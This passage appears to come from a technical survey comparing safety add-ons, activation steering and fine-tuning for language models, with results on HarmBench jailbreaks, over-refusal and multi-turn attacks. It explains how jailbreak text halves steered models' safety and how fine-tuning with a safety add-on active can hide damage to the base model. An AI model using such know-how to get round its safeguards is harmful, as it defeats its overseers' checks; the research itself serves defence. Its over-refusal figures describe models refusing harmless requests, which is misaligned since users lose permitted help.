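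### The Stable Value Guidance Transformer

The Stable Value Guidance Transformer (SVGT), from Chen, Sun and colleagues' ICML paper *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026), also reads hidden states, but returns its result as extra vectors for the base model to attend to. This resembles prefix-tuning, and SVGT updates the vectors while the base model writes. "Value" here means norms such as safety, not expected reward.

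SVGT reads one layer in the middle or later part of the model, such as layer 20 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B. A value encoder compresses the hidden states from that layer, which have 3,072 numbers each, into a value state u of 256 numbers. One path in the encoder checks the text itself for signs of harm. The other compares the text with the prompt, because whether a reply is dangerous can depend on the question.

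A discriminator then rates how risky the value state is. It is a single linear layer, D(u) = w·u + b, where a positive score indicates danger. Like PPLM, SVGT uses the gradient of the classifier's score to find a correction. But it calculates the gradient only with respect to u, so it doesn't need a backward pass through the base model. With the default step size, the formula in the appendix reduces to

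Δu = −max(0, D(u)) · w/‖w‖².

Suppose w = (3, 4), b = 0 and u = (1, 0.5). The score is 5, so the correction is −5 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8). The corrected state is (0.4, −0.3), whose score is 0. The correction always moves a state with a positive score to the boundary between safe and risky, and a state with a negative score is left unchanged.

The gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere, so Δu always points in the same direction and only its length varies. Its length indicates how risky the text is, but Δu carries no information about the kind of risk. Any adaptation to the particular request has to come from the hidden state, which the next component also receives.

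That component turns the correction into bridge tokens, five to ten vectors that don't correspond to any words. Each bridge token starts as a learned query that attends to the current hidden state and an enlarged version of Δu. The component adds a scaled version of the result to the hidden state. The scale starts near zero, so early in training the bridge tokens look like a neutral continuation of the prompt. The program inserts them just after the prompt, where all later layers can attend to them.

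Every five tokens, the module reads the hidden states again and calculates new bridge tokens. To avoid sudden changes, it blends 80% of the old bridge tokens with 20% of the new. If the text suddenly became dangerous and stayed that way, the bridge tokens would move about two-thirds of the way to their new values after five updates, or 25 tokens. Chen and colleagues found that bridge tokens that never changed, or that changed completely at each update, were less safe than this blend.

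They also tried adding the correction directly to the hidden states, as activation steering does. This raised perplexity from 6.71 to 10.28, compared with 7.34 for bridge tokens. This suggests that giving the model extra tokens to attend to disturbs its writing less than changing its hidden states directly, although bridge tokens also affect later hidden states through attention.

### How SVGT learns

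Chen and colleagues train the module in three stages and keep the base model frozen throughout. They first take the part of the encoder that does not use the prompt and train it with the discriminator to separate harmful from harmless texts. The data include toxic comments and unsafe requests that are recognisable as harmful on their own.

The next stage trains the path that uses context on pairs of prompts and responses. The older path still learns, but 50 times more slowly, so that it keeps what it learned. For Llama 3.2 3B, adding context raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.78 to 0.91 on BeaverTails, where the harm often depends on the prompt. Adding context made almost no difference on WildGuardMix, where most harmful text is explicit.

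In the final stage, Chen and colleagues freeze the encoder and discriminator and train only the part that produces bridge tokens, using prompts paired with safe responses. One term of the loss rewards the model for predicting the safe response, and another penalises a high risk score at every position in that response. A third, smaller term keeps the bridge tokens about as large as the prompt's last hidden state.

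The finished module acts most strongly at a few generation steps. When asked how to make a bomb, the guided Llama model differed sharply from the unguided one at the 2nd, 11th and 13th steps and much less in between. At the first step, the bridge tokens raised the probability of "I", the usual start of a refusal, by 0.46 and the probability of ending the response immediately by 0.15.

### Testing SVGT

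Chen and colleagues report two kinds of safety results. The less independent one is the "harmful score", the risk that the discriminator assigns to the model's output. For Llama 3.2 3B, it fell from 29.7 to 7.8 on WildGuardMix and from 59.0 to 28.6 on BeaverTails. But the final stage of training teaches the bridge tokens to lower that same discriminator's scores, so a lower harmful score partly shows that the training worked as designed.

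In one example, GPT-2 was asked for instructions on destroying a historical artefact, and the unguided model replied with an irrelevant passage about engines and propellers. The discriminator rated this reply's risk at 0.975, even though it contained nothing harmful.

HarmBench is a more independent test because a separate classifier decides whether an attack succeeded. Chen and colleagues used 200 harmful behaviours and five attacks on each. A program generated the attacks by searching for text that makes a model comply. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B. The refusal rate is the share of responses that contain phrases such as "I cannot".

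| Method | Attack success (%) | Refusals (%) | Perplexity on safe text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 67.0 | 27.5 | 6.71 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 37.0 | 70.5 | 6.92 |
| Prefix-tuning | 31.5 | 68.0 | – |
| DExperts | 29.0 | 66.5 | – |
| Activation steering (ITI) | 28.7 | 65.0 | 11.01 |
| DPO with LoRA | 25.5 | 69.2 | 9.21 |
| SVGT | 18.5 | 75.5 | 7.34 |

Other judge models gave similar results to the HarmBench classifier. On 100 of the prompts, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama Guard 2 measured attack success rates of 63% to 67% without guidance and 20% to 21% with SVGT, so SVGT is probably not just exploiting one classifier's mistakes.

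The comparison with prefix-tuning is the most informative about the design. Chen and colleagues gave the prefix ten vectors and trained it with the same safety loss, so bridge tokens differ mainly in that they depend on the request and change during the response. Together, these differences reduced attack success by 13 percentage points. The lead over DPO is less certain, because the DPO baseline used only a rank-8 LoRA and training texts of at most 256 tokens, and a more thorough run might have closed the gap.

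The refusal rates are the least reliable results. For the artefact request, the guided GPT-2 wrote "I cannot recommend it enough" and then praised resources for preserving artefacts. The keyword test counted this as a refusal. The reply is harmless, but a model that understood the request would not have given it.

SVGT had little effect on other abilities. On Llama, accuracy fell from 55% to 53% on 1,000 MMLU questions and from 64% to 61% on 500 arithmetic problems, and neither drop is clearly larger than chance could produce. Of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the guided model refused 41 and the unguided model refused 37.

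The main drawback is slower generation. SVGT needed only 3% more memory, but generation took 52% to 65% longer. Chen and colleagues estimate that storing the updated bridge tokens in the attention layers adds only about 2.4% to the computation per token. The delay was also similar whether SVGT updated the bridge tokens at every generated token or at every tenth. Most of the delay therefore seems to come from work that doesn't depend on how often the bridge tokens change, and better code might reduce it. LST+ with its switch adds under 2% to the arithmetic, though the two papers measure overhead differently.

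### Neither module was tested on a changed base model

Krishna and colleagues present DSAs as modular because a developer can update the safety component without retraining the base model. They report no experiment, in the paper or its appendices, in which someone fine-tunes the base model and keeps the old adapter. They trained a separate detector for each of four instruction-tuned models, and trained and tested the adapters that change the text on a single version of Zephyr.

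Chen and colleagues likewise trained a new SVGT module for each of their four base models and evaluated it on that model. In their appendices, they also tested it on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations absent from its training data. The encoder's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.96 to 0.79, while that of a linear classifier on the raw hidden states fell from 0.88 to 0.55, close to guessing. SVGT still cut attack success on 100 ToxicChat prompts from 67% to 23%. These results show that the module tolerates some change in the text being processed, but the tests did not change the base model's weights.

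Fine-tuning shifts the hidden states, which could affect both the detector and the adapter in a DSA. If the detector stopped recognising harmful requests, the program would leave λ at 1 and the adapter would have no effect, even if the adapter itself still worked perfectly. If the detector still worked but the adapter handled the new hidden states poorly, the program would switch on an adapter that produced poor text. A useful test would therefore have to measure the two parts separately. Replacing LST+ would also take a lot of compute for such a small component, since its initial training took about a day on eight A100 GPUs and DPO took another 15 to 25 hours.

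*HyperSafe* (2026) applies a ladder side network to models that have already been fine-tuned. The network has about 3% as many parameters as the base model and uses the gates of the original ladder design, but it produces only a safety score for the prompt. The program returns the base model's answer if the score is safe and a refusal if it isn't. This avoids one possible failure, because the side network never has to produce logits that work with the fine-tuned model's.

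## How add-ons compare with fine-tuning and activation steering

Few experiments compare all three approaches. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) observes that studies of activation steering usually compare one steering method with another, or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning. The table below combines results from separate experiments, so most of its figures can be compared only roughly. The perplexities can be compared with one another because they come from one set of tests on Llama 3.2 3B.

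| | Fine-tuning | Activation steering | Add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Weights in any layer | Hidden states, usually by a fixed vector | Logits, or the vectors the model attends to |
| Perplexity on safe text (6.71 without guidance) | 9.21 (DPO with LoRA) | 11.01 (ITI) | 7.34 (SVGT) |
| Compute per token | Nothing extra once merged | Almost nothing extra | From almost nothing extra (HeadEdit) to about 21 times the base model's total (value-augmented sampling with a full-size scorer) |
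| Training data | Often thousands of examples or more | Often a few hundred pairs | From 50 pairs (HeadEdit) to 10 million samples (FUDGE's couplets) |
| Undoing it | Restore the old weights or unload the LoRA | Stop adding the vector | Detach the file |
| Changing its strength | Rescale an unmerged LoRA | Change the coefficient | Change α, β or λ |

The last two rows depend mostly on how the developer stores the change. Unloading or rescaling an unmerged LoRA is about as easy as doing the same to a steering vector, so reversibility alone is a weak reason to prefer an add-on. Storage size is rarely a strong reason either, because both are tiny compared with the model. *Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) reports that a steering vector for a 7-billion-parameter model takes up less than 10 kB, and a comparable LoRA-type adapter about 50 MB. The paper's whole procedure, which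 builds a vector from a model's own right and wrong answers, took about 100 seconds.

What each approach can express, and what it damages along the way, needs more than a table.

### Steering as a weight update

Some kinds of activation steering have exactly the same effect as a change to the weights. Adila and Cooper, of Sprocket Lab at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, worked out which ones, first in a 2025 post, *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, and then with colleagues in a longer 2026 paper, *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*.

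Each block of a transformer first updates the hidden state by attention and then passes the result, x, through a small network called an MLP. The MLP multiplies x by a matrix W₁, applies a nonlinear function φ to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂. Writing F(x) for φ(W₁x), and leaving out normalisation, the block's output is

x + W₂F(x).

The x in this sum is the skip connection, which carries the hidden state around the MLP unchanged. (Llama and Qwen use a gated MLP with three matrices, but the argument is the same.)

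Small changes to the two matrices change the MLP's output by approximately

ΔW₂ F(x) + W₂ D ΔW₁ x,

where D is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes of φ. Adding a vector δ to the MLP's input instead changes the output by approximately

W₂ D W₁ δ.

If some δ satisfies W₁δ = ΔW₁x, adding δ to the MLP's input x has the same effect as changing W₁ by ΔW₁. But this steering has no term that corresponds to the change to W₂. A δ chosen separately for each token might still compensate for the missing term, whereas a small adapter has to use one rule that works for every token.

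Steering after the MLP can imitate changes to W₂, the MLP's output matrix. If an adapter multiplies the MLP's output by a matrix A and adds the result back, the new output is (I + A)W₂F(x), the same as if W₂ were replaced by (I + A)W₂. If A is low-rank, a LoRA on W₂ could make the same change. However, the adapter can't read or rescale the x in the skip connection.

Steering after the whole block can, because it multiplies the sum:

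(I + A)(x + W₂F(x)).

The location matters only because it determines the adapter's input. A fixed steering vector has the same effect whether it is added just before or just after the skip connection rejoins the MLP's output, because the resulting sum is the same.

In a Llama model, Adila and colleagues found that the MLP's output was 40% to 70% of the size of the whole block's output, depending on the layer. They treat this ratio as a limit on how much of fine-tuning's effect can be covered by steering after the MLP, but it doesn't measure the change that fine-tuning makes.

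### What steering after the block can match

With no limit on the adapter, steering after each block can match fine-tuning perfectly. The program runs the fine-tuned model, subtracts the original hidden state from the fine-tuned one, and adds the difference back to the original. This "oracle" is useless in practice because it needs the fine-tuned model, but it gives smaller adapters something to aim at. Adila and Cooper found that the oracle's vectors nearly fit in a low-dimensional subspace. Even so, replacing the oracle with its best linear approximation gave output about as far from the fine-tuned model's as ReFT's, or further. (ReFT is an earlier method that trains low-rank changes to hidden states.)

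A linear adapter after the block can also reproduce any linear adapter after the MLP if x and the MLP's output occupy separate subspaces, because it can then act on the MLP's output without acting on x. When the subspaces overlap, the relative error is a weighted average of sin²θ, where the angles θ measure how differently the two adapters' inputs and targets vary across the data.

Training adapters directly on a task worked better than copying the oracle. Adila and colleagues put a rank-8 linear adapter after every block and tested the adapters on six tasks, including yes-or-no questions and arithmetic. On Llama 3.2 1B, their average accuracy was 0.2 points below that of full fine-tuning, compared with 2.2 below for LoRA and 6.5 below for ReFT. The number of trained parameters was 0.04% of the model's total for the adapters and 0.45% for LoRA. A fixed vector after every block, trained in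 the same way, was 2.6 points below full fine-tuning, so making the change depend on the hidden state raised accuracy by about 2.4 points.

According to the abstract, the method consistently beats LoRA, but LoRA was ahead on all six tasks with Qwen 3 4B. LoRA averaged 0.8 points above full fine-tuning on those tasks, and the adapter averaged about 0.9 below it. In open-ended instruction following on Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning won 11.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, the best adapter 11.3% and LoRA 10.5%. With standard errors of about half a point, those results are too close to rank. In reinforcement learning on arithmetic, the adapter beat LoRA by 84.7% to 81.5%. These experiments don't isolate the effect of location, because the adapter also lacks some of the constraints that ReFT places on its matrices.

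### Training weights and hidden states together

Changing W₂ can rescale F(x) but not x, while steering after the block rescales both by the same factor. Suppose x is a single number, F(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the task requires an output of 2x + 3F(x). The target is then 5 at x = 1 and −2 at x = −1.

In this example, the target outputs are −2 at x = −1 and 5 at x = 1. Fine-tuning W₂ gives x + aF(x), which stays at −1 when x = −1, whatever the value of a. Steering gives b(x + F(x)), which is correct at x = −1 if b = 2 but then gives 4 instead of 5 at x = 1. Using both gives b(x + aF(x)), which matches both targets when b = 2 and a = 1.5. Real fine-tuning is less restricted than this, since it can also change the weights inside F and in other layers.

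When Adila and colleagues trained a LoRA and an adapter together, the two at first learned nearly the same directions. To reduce this overlap, they removed from the adapter's output any part in the space the LoRA could already write to.

The constrained combination brought small gains. Across three models and three tasks, it scored higher than every alternative in three of nine cases and tied for the best in two. The reported advantage of up to 3.8 points matches one comparison on Llama 3.2 1B, where the combination answered 88.5% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a rank-8 LoRA answered 84.7%. But a rank-16 LoRA, with slightly more parameters than the combination, reached 88.4%. Across the nine cases, the combination beat the rank-16 LoRA by at most 0.6 points and trailed it by as much as 5.0. Algebraically, combining the two is more expressive, but at this scale a larger LoRA was usually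 about as good.

### Training only the output head

An output-layer correction such as HeadEdit resembles steering only after the last block, so it can't change how earlier layers process the prompt. In *Large Decision Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this limitation matters.

Their task was to make decisions rather than write open-ended text. The prompt contains context, a question and a list of lettered options. The model reads it once, and the program compares the logits of the option letters without generating any text. The 26 rows of the unembedding matrix for the letters therefore act as the output head. In Qwen3.5-9B, these rows contain about 106,000 parameters, while a rank-16 LoRA for the same model trains about 40 million.

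Chen and colleagues trained only those rows and searched 120 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and training length. Validation accuracy levelled off near 72.8%, against 71.8% for the untuned model. LoRA reached 77.1% with a single fixed recipe, even though the search gave the head an advantage.

The gap was wider on decision rules that were not in either version's training data. LoRA raised accuracy there from 52.5% to 66.1%, while the head scored 52.2%. On a separate set of human-labelled questions, the untuned model scored 69.4%, the head 69.5% and LoRA 75.0%. The head made the model's confidence match its accuracy more closely, but so did adjusting the temperature, which is a single number.

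The letters probably make this task especially hard for a head. "A" might mean "approve the refund" in one prompt and "the claim is false" in the next, so a fixed row for "A" helps only if earlier layers have already identified A as the answer. Starting a tool call means much the same in every prompt, which may be why HeadEdit could improve tool decisions from the final hidden state. Chen and colleagues tested only a linear head on one model. A nonlinear head or a side network that reads earlier layers might do better.

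In an earlier experiment on the same 9B model, LoRA achieved 88% of its full improvement with one-sixteenth of the training data, about 2,700 examples. Scaling the finished update down to 65% of its size then raised accuracy by another 0.7 points. Fine-tuning can therefore also work with little data and be adjusted after training, but here it had to change the model's internals.

### When a steering vector pushes the wrong way

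Activation steering changes the model's internal activations, but a fixed vector makes the same change for every prompt, and the later layers respond differently depending on the prompt. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how often steering has the opposite of its intended effect in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat and tested it on 36 sets of two-choice questions, with each set covering one behaviour or attitude. For every question, they compared the log-odds of the desired answer with and without steering.

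Steering raised the log-odds on average but lowered them for about a third of questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. A drop doesn't always change the answer, since log-odds that fall from 3 to 2.5 still favour the same token. But a vector that lowers the log-odds for half of the questions is close to useless for controlling individual responses, even if its average effect is positive.

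A steering vector works best when the differences it averages point in similar directions. Suppose half of the differences are (4, 0) and half are (−2, 1). Their average, (1, 0.5), points roughly the same way as the first group, but its dot product with the second is −1.5, so steering moves the hidden state away from the desired behaviour for that group. Braun and colleagues found that behaviours with more consistent differences had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. Behaviours were also easier to steer when their positive and negative examples were easier to separate along the steering direction.

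Rewording the training prompts didn't solve the problem. Seven types of prompt produced vectors that sometimes pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but all seven performed about equally well. Braun's longer thesis on the same data, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), attributes the failures to behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly, which no single direction captures. The correlations are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, and they come from one model and multiple-choice answers.

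A fixed correction to the logits can't reverse in this way, because it shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every prompt. HeadEdit's correction can reverse, because its sign depends on which way the hidden state points along a chosen direction.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that activation steering matched or beat prompting for the broadest targets but fell behind as the targets became more detailed, even when the vector was trained with gradients. One response is to vary the steering strength with the text. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained steering modules to reproduce a prompt's changes to the hidden states, and their best versions compared well with other steering methods.

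### Safety damage that standard checks miss

A steering method can work on nearly every ordinary prompt and still weaken related behaviour. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) distinguish three kinds of specificity, or freedom from side effects. General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it keeps closely related behaviour, and robust specificity means that it still keeps that behaviour when the inputs change, for example under attack.

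Goyal and Daumé mainly study over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request that looks dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should make the model answer such requests while it keeps refusing harmful ones. They tested five steering methods on four instruction-tuned models, and also trained the vectors to preserve refusals of harmful requests so that the methods had a fair chance of avoiding damage.

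The results for a simple average-difference vector on Llama 3.1 8B show how the first two checks can mislead:

| Measure | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmless but suspicious requests | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Safety on plain harmful requests | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak | 0.55 | 0.27 |

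Neither the drop in MMLU nor the drop in safety on plain requests was statistically significant. A developer who ran only those tests would probably approve the vector. But when Goyal and Daumé put text designed to bypass the model's refusals in front of the same harmful requests, the safety score halved. It fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of method and model.

One of the five methods removes any part of the steering direction that overlaps with the direction for refusing harmful requests. Even that method lost 25 points on Llama 3.1 8B. In a plot of the hidden states, harmful requests with a jailbreak lie much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones do. A vector that encourages the model to answer harmless-looking requests may therefore also encourage it to answer harmful requests with a jailbreak.

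Goyal and Daumé also tested steering against answers that are unfaithful to their source material. Steering again mostly preserved the first two kinds of specificity but not the third. They didn't run the same tests on a fine-tuned model or a separate add-on, so the results don't show that steering is worse than either in this respect. Add-ons could have the same weakness. HeadEdit's refusal tests, for example, don't rule it out, because they covered control specificity but not jailbreaks.

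### Constitutional Adapters

Steering can also make a model more resistant to jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small components on examples of principled behaviour instead of examples of attacks. Claude Opus 5 took the principles in Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values Claude models should follow, and turned them into about 18,000 conversations and stories in which an AI handles difficult situations well. A second, equally large collection came from a handbook about careful work that contained no ethical content.

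They trained one component on each collection from identical starting weights. In one version the component is a rank-4 LoRA on the attention layers, and the two are easy to subtract:

ΔW = B_C A_C − B_K A_K.

C stands for the constitution and K for the control, and each product BA is the weight change from one LoRA. The result is a rank-8 LoRA, which the program multiplies by a strength α and adds to the frozen weights.

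The other version is a steering vector v whose strength depends on the hidden state. It adds max(0, w·h + b) v, so it does nothing unless the hidden state h lies far enough along a learned direction w. The program runs the constitution and control components on the same hidden state and subtracts the control's output from the constitution's. Subtracting their learned parameters would be meaningless because the cutoff at zero makes the function nonlinear.

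Subtraction is meant to remove what the two collections share, such as their format and tone, but the control component also made the model more willing to answer everything, including harmful requests. If the constitution component shifted the log-odds of refusing an attack by +1 and the control by −1, and the effects were additive, subtracting the control would give a shift of +2. Some of the benefit may therefore come from reversing a general tendency to comply rather than from isolating the constitution's values.

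Most of the tests used Qwen3.5-4B. Lowet and Kurzeja compared the adapters with refusal steering, which adds a fixed vector that separates refused from answered requests, and with two system prompts, one about safety and one summarising the constitution. Against short, fixed jailbreaks, all the defences worked about equally well. When unrelated text separated the system prompt from the attack, the prompts became less effective and eventually did worse than no prompt. The adapters and refusal steering, which act at every token, remained effective.

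The adapters had their biggest advantage in conversations where an attacker adjusts the attack over several turns. Subtracted adapters raised the share of attacks the model resisted by about 30 percentage points, more than three times the gain from refusal steering. The constitution component alone raised that share by about 15 points.

As a side effect, the subtracted adapters and refusal steering both raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points at the default strength of α = 1, somewhat more than the system prompts did. General knowledge and arithmetic barely changed, but coding and tool use got worse.

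Lowet and Kurzeja could also compare the methods across a range of strengths because α is adjustable. In multi-turn attacks, the LoRA version gave a better trade-off than refusal steering at every strength and also beat both system prompts. The steering version resisted more attacks only at α = 1 or above, where it refused more harmless requests. A provider could keep α low for most users and raise it during a conversation that looks like an attack.

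The better of the two versions is a LoRA, which is a form of fine-tuning, so the results support this training data and the subtraction more than any particular place of attachment. Effects were smaller and more variable in three other model families. Lowet and Kurzeja did not compare the adapters with full fine-tuning or test them against attackers who can inspect them. They trained most of the adapters on an earlier checkpoint than the one they tested, which is relevant to whether adapters keep working after the model changes.

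### Where fine-tuning wins

Fine-tuning most clearly outperforms add-ons when the base model lacks a skill or doesn't yet work out what the task requires. This happened in the decision task and in coding, where proxy-tuned models solved far fewer Python problems than directly tuned ones. Fine-tuning can also change habits that depend on the whole response, such as length. A LoRA shortened Llama's answers to math problems far more than a fixed logit bias did.

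Cui and Chen found a similar limit for steering vectors. Across three models, their introspective vectors raised accuracy by an average of 10.1% on tests of social bias and 34.8% on two tests of truthfulness and sycophancy. On science and law-school admission questions, only one of the three models improved reliably, by 2.6 to 7.2 points. They concluded that steering can't yet replace training the model's weights for specialised knowledge or advanced reasoning.

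Within its range, steering can still beat fine-tuning. On TruthfulQA, Cui and Chen's vectors raised Vicuna 7B's accuracy by 22%, compared with 9% for supervised fine-tuning, and using both was no better than steering alone. This result comes from one model and one benchmark, and a different fine-tuning run might have done better.

Fine-tuning also saves computation at run time when the alternative is a slow add-on that must process every token of a heavily used model. Training may take hours or days, but a merged update adds no computation when the model is used later. Merged changes also stay with the weights when the model is copied, a practical advantage that benchmarks don't measure. An add-on or steering vector works only if whoever runs the model attaches it. A company can ensure this on its own servers, but not after it has released the weights.

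## Fine-tuning the base model under a separate add-on

Fine-tuning the base model does not change a separate add-on's file. The add-on can still lose its effect, because the output depends on the sum of its contribution and the base model's.

### A constant push on a moving base

In the two-token example, the base model starts at log-odds of 0, and the add-on's +2 raises the desired token's probability from 0.50 to 0.88. Suppose a customer fine-tunes the base model on data in which that token is rare, and the base model's log-odds fall to −3. The add-on still contributes +2, so the combined log-odds are −1 and the probability is 0.27.

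The add-on is as strong as before. It still multiplies the odds of the desired token by 7.4, and without it that token's probability would be only 0.05. But the model now usually chooses the undesired token. The developer could bring the probability back to 0.88 by raising the add-on's strength until it contributes +5. The KL divergence from the unsteered model would then be 2.33 instead of 0.33, so the add-on would override much more of what the customer's model had learned.

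If fine-tuning changes the base only slightly, the steered output also changes only slightly. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a reward model that reads text and whose scores are added to the base's log-probabilities. If the KL divergence between the old and new base is at most ε, the divergence between the two steered distributions is at most of order √ε. The proof assumes that the largest value of exp(reward) is not too many times the average. It covers one token at a time, and small differences can add up over a long response. In the example above, the bases differ by 0.86 and the steered distributions by 0.83, so the add-on barely reduces the difference.

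An add-on with a larger contribution can withstand a larger shift. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model on arithmetic solutions that put four hash marks before the final answer, then used it to steer untuned 13B and 70B models. At least 99.7% of the steered solutions had the hash marks, a format that only the small model had learned. An add-on that can make such unlikely tokens rank first would probably withstand a shift of −3.

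Fine-tuning can also move the base in the same direction as the add-on. If the customer's data raise the base to +2, the sum is 4 and the probability 0.98. This may be harmless for an add-on that promotes politeness, but one that discourages unnecessary tool calls could start to suppress necessary ones. The sum can overshoot because developers often fit an add-on to what one base lacks. Chijiwa and colleagues, for example, add the frozen base's log-probabilities during training, so their reward model learns only the difference between the data and the base. If fine-tuning later teaches the base part of that difference, the reward model still adds the full difference.

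### When hidden states drift

An add-on that reads hidden states can fail even if the base model's own output probabilities haven't changed. In the earlier HeadEdit example, the log-odds of a tool call were the sum of the hidden state's two entries, and the correction subtracted the first entry from that sum. For h = (3, −1), the correction lowered the log-odds from 2 to −1, which reduced the probability of a call to 0.27.

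Suppose unrelated fine-tuning changes h to (1, 1). The base's log-odds are still 2, so the unsteered model behaves as before. The correction is now only −1, however, so the steered probability is 0.73. If h instead becomes (−1, 3), the correction is +1, and the edit raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.95. HeadEdit's stored directions are the same in all three cases.

Prefixes and bridge tokens supply vectors to the base model, so they also depend on how later layers process those vectors. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) provide some evidence in *Steering Awareness* that fine-tuning can change that processing. They trained Gemma 2 9B to report concept vectors added to its hidden states at layer 28 of 42. In both the original and the trained model, a linear map could predict fairly well how an added vector would change the hidden state near the end of the network. But inserting the change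 predicted for the original model did not trigger detection in the trained one, so fine-tuning had apparently redirected the vector's effect. Ordinary fine-tuning might redirect such effects less, since this model was trained to detect the vectors.

### When a scorer's predictions go out of date

A prefix scorer that reads only text is unaffected by drift in the base model's hidden states, but it still predicts how the old base would have finished the response. Even a scorer that was perfect for the old base can therefore be wrong for the fine-tuned one.

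Suppose the reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. With the old base, 90% of responses that start with token A are safe, compared with 50% of those that start with token B. At β = 0.2, the scorer adds (0.9 − 0.5)/0.2 = 2 to the log-odds of A over B. If the base gives A and B equal probability, steering this one choice raises the share of safe responses from 70% to 85%.

Now suppose that after fine-tuning, A leads to a safe response 50% of the time and B 70%. A correct scorer would contribute −1, but the old one still contributes +2. If the base still gives both tokens equal probability, steering lowers the share of safe responses from 60% to 52%. A developer who checked only the next-token probabilities would see A at its usual probability of 0.88 and conclude that the add-on worked.

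The table summarises which problems each kind of add-on is exposed to. It follows from how the add-ons work and doesn't report test results.

| Add-on | Shift in the base's logits | Hidden-state drift | Outdated predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small expert and anti-expert | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed logit bias learned from the base's responses | Yes | No | Partly |
| Prefix scorer that reads text | Yes | No | Yes |
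| Safety filter that reads hidden states | Little | Yes | Yes |
| LM-Steer or HeadEdit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Side network that changes the text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prefix-tuning | Yes | Yes, in how later layers use the prefix | No |

A shift in the base model affects the filter less, because the filter removes a low-scoring token however likely the base model makes it. But the filter's threshold was set using safe responses from the original base model, so the limit on unnecessary interventions may no longer hold after fine-tuning.

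### Why it matters whether the add-on is on during training

In the cases so far, the customer fine-tuned the bare model and attached the add-on afterwards. The outcome is different if the add-on is active during fine-tuning.

Let b be the base's log-odds for the desired token and a the add-on's fixed contribution. If the desired token makes up a share p of the customer's data, the log-odds that fit the data are y = log(p/(1 − p)). With the add-on on, the usual training loss is

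L(b) = −p log σ(b + a) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(b + a)),

where σ turns log-odds into a probability. Its slope with respect to b is σ(b + a) − p, which is zero when b + a = y. The base therefore learns b = y − a, the data minus the add-on's contribution. With the add-on off, the same calculation gives b = y, and attaching the add-on later gives y + a.

If the data correspond to y = −3 and the add-on contributes +2, the results are:

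| Add-on during training | Base's log-odds afterwards | Probability with add-on | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | −3 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| On | −5 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

After fine-tuning, the model with the add-on attached matches the customer's data exactly, just as it would if it had never been steered. Detaching the add-on makes the desired token even rarer, so the add-on appears indispensable.

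This assumes that training can move the base freely. Penalties on change and short training runs both limit the movement. A simple stand-in for this is to minimise

(b + s − y)² + k(b − b₀)²,

where s is a if the add-on is on and 0 if it is off, b₀ is the base's original log-odds, and k is the resistance to change. The minimum is b = (y − s + k b₀)/(1 + k). Having the add-on on therefore lowers the base's log-odds by an extra a/(1 + k). With k = 0, the base cancels the whole contribution, with k = 1 half of it, and with a very large k almost none.

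Cancellation also depends on the data. If the customer collected training responses from the steered model, y already includes the add-on's contribution, so fitting y doesn't require the base to change. If the base does learn to cancel the add-on, it may do so only on prompts that resemble the training data.

Keeping a safety add-on active during fine-tuning can hide damage to the base model. Suppose an unwanted trait has log-odds of 2 in the training data and the add-on contributes −2. If the add-on is inactive during training, the base model learns log-odds of 2, and attaching the add-on afterwards brings the total to 0. If the add-on is active, the base model learns 4, so the total is still 2. The steered model then shows the trait with probability 0.88, and the base model alone shows it with probability 0.98.

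### Preventative steering

Work on persona vectors in 2025 used this cancellation to advantage. A persona vector is a steering vector for a personality trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that adding the vector during fine-tuning means the model does not have to shift in that direction to fit the data. The model can then learn the rest of the data without learning the unwanted trait.

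In the notation above, the training data set the target for an unwanted trait at y = 2 and the vector contributes a = 2, so the base can stay at 0. When the developer removes the vector after training and before deployment, the trait has probability 0.50 instead of the 0.88 that ordinary fine-tuning would produce. The algebra is the same as for a helpful add-on that the base learns to cancel, except that here the developer adds the unwanted behaviour on purpose and plans to remove it.

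The textbook's account agrees with the derivation, but it describes a mechanism and doesn't measure how much of a vector the base model cancels. A real vector also changes the hidden state by a fixed amount, which can affect the log-odds differently on different prompts, so preventative steering could block too much of the trait on some prompts and too little on others.

### KL-then-steer

Steering can also damage ordinary answers. KL-then-steer, from Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, tries to train the base to cancel that damage while keeping the safety benefit. During training, a program adds steering vectors to a copy of the model and penalises

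E[KL(steered copy ‖ original unsteered model)],

averaged over steering vectors and ordinary requests. On these requests, the best possible result is complete cancellation. Stickland and colleagues acknowledge that naive training of this kind should, in theory, weaken the effect of steering on any behaviour. They say it still works on jailbreaks because those prompts are unlike the general questions used for training.

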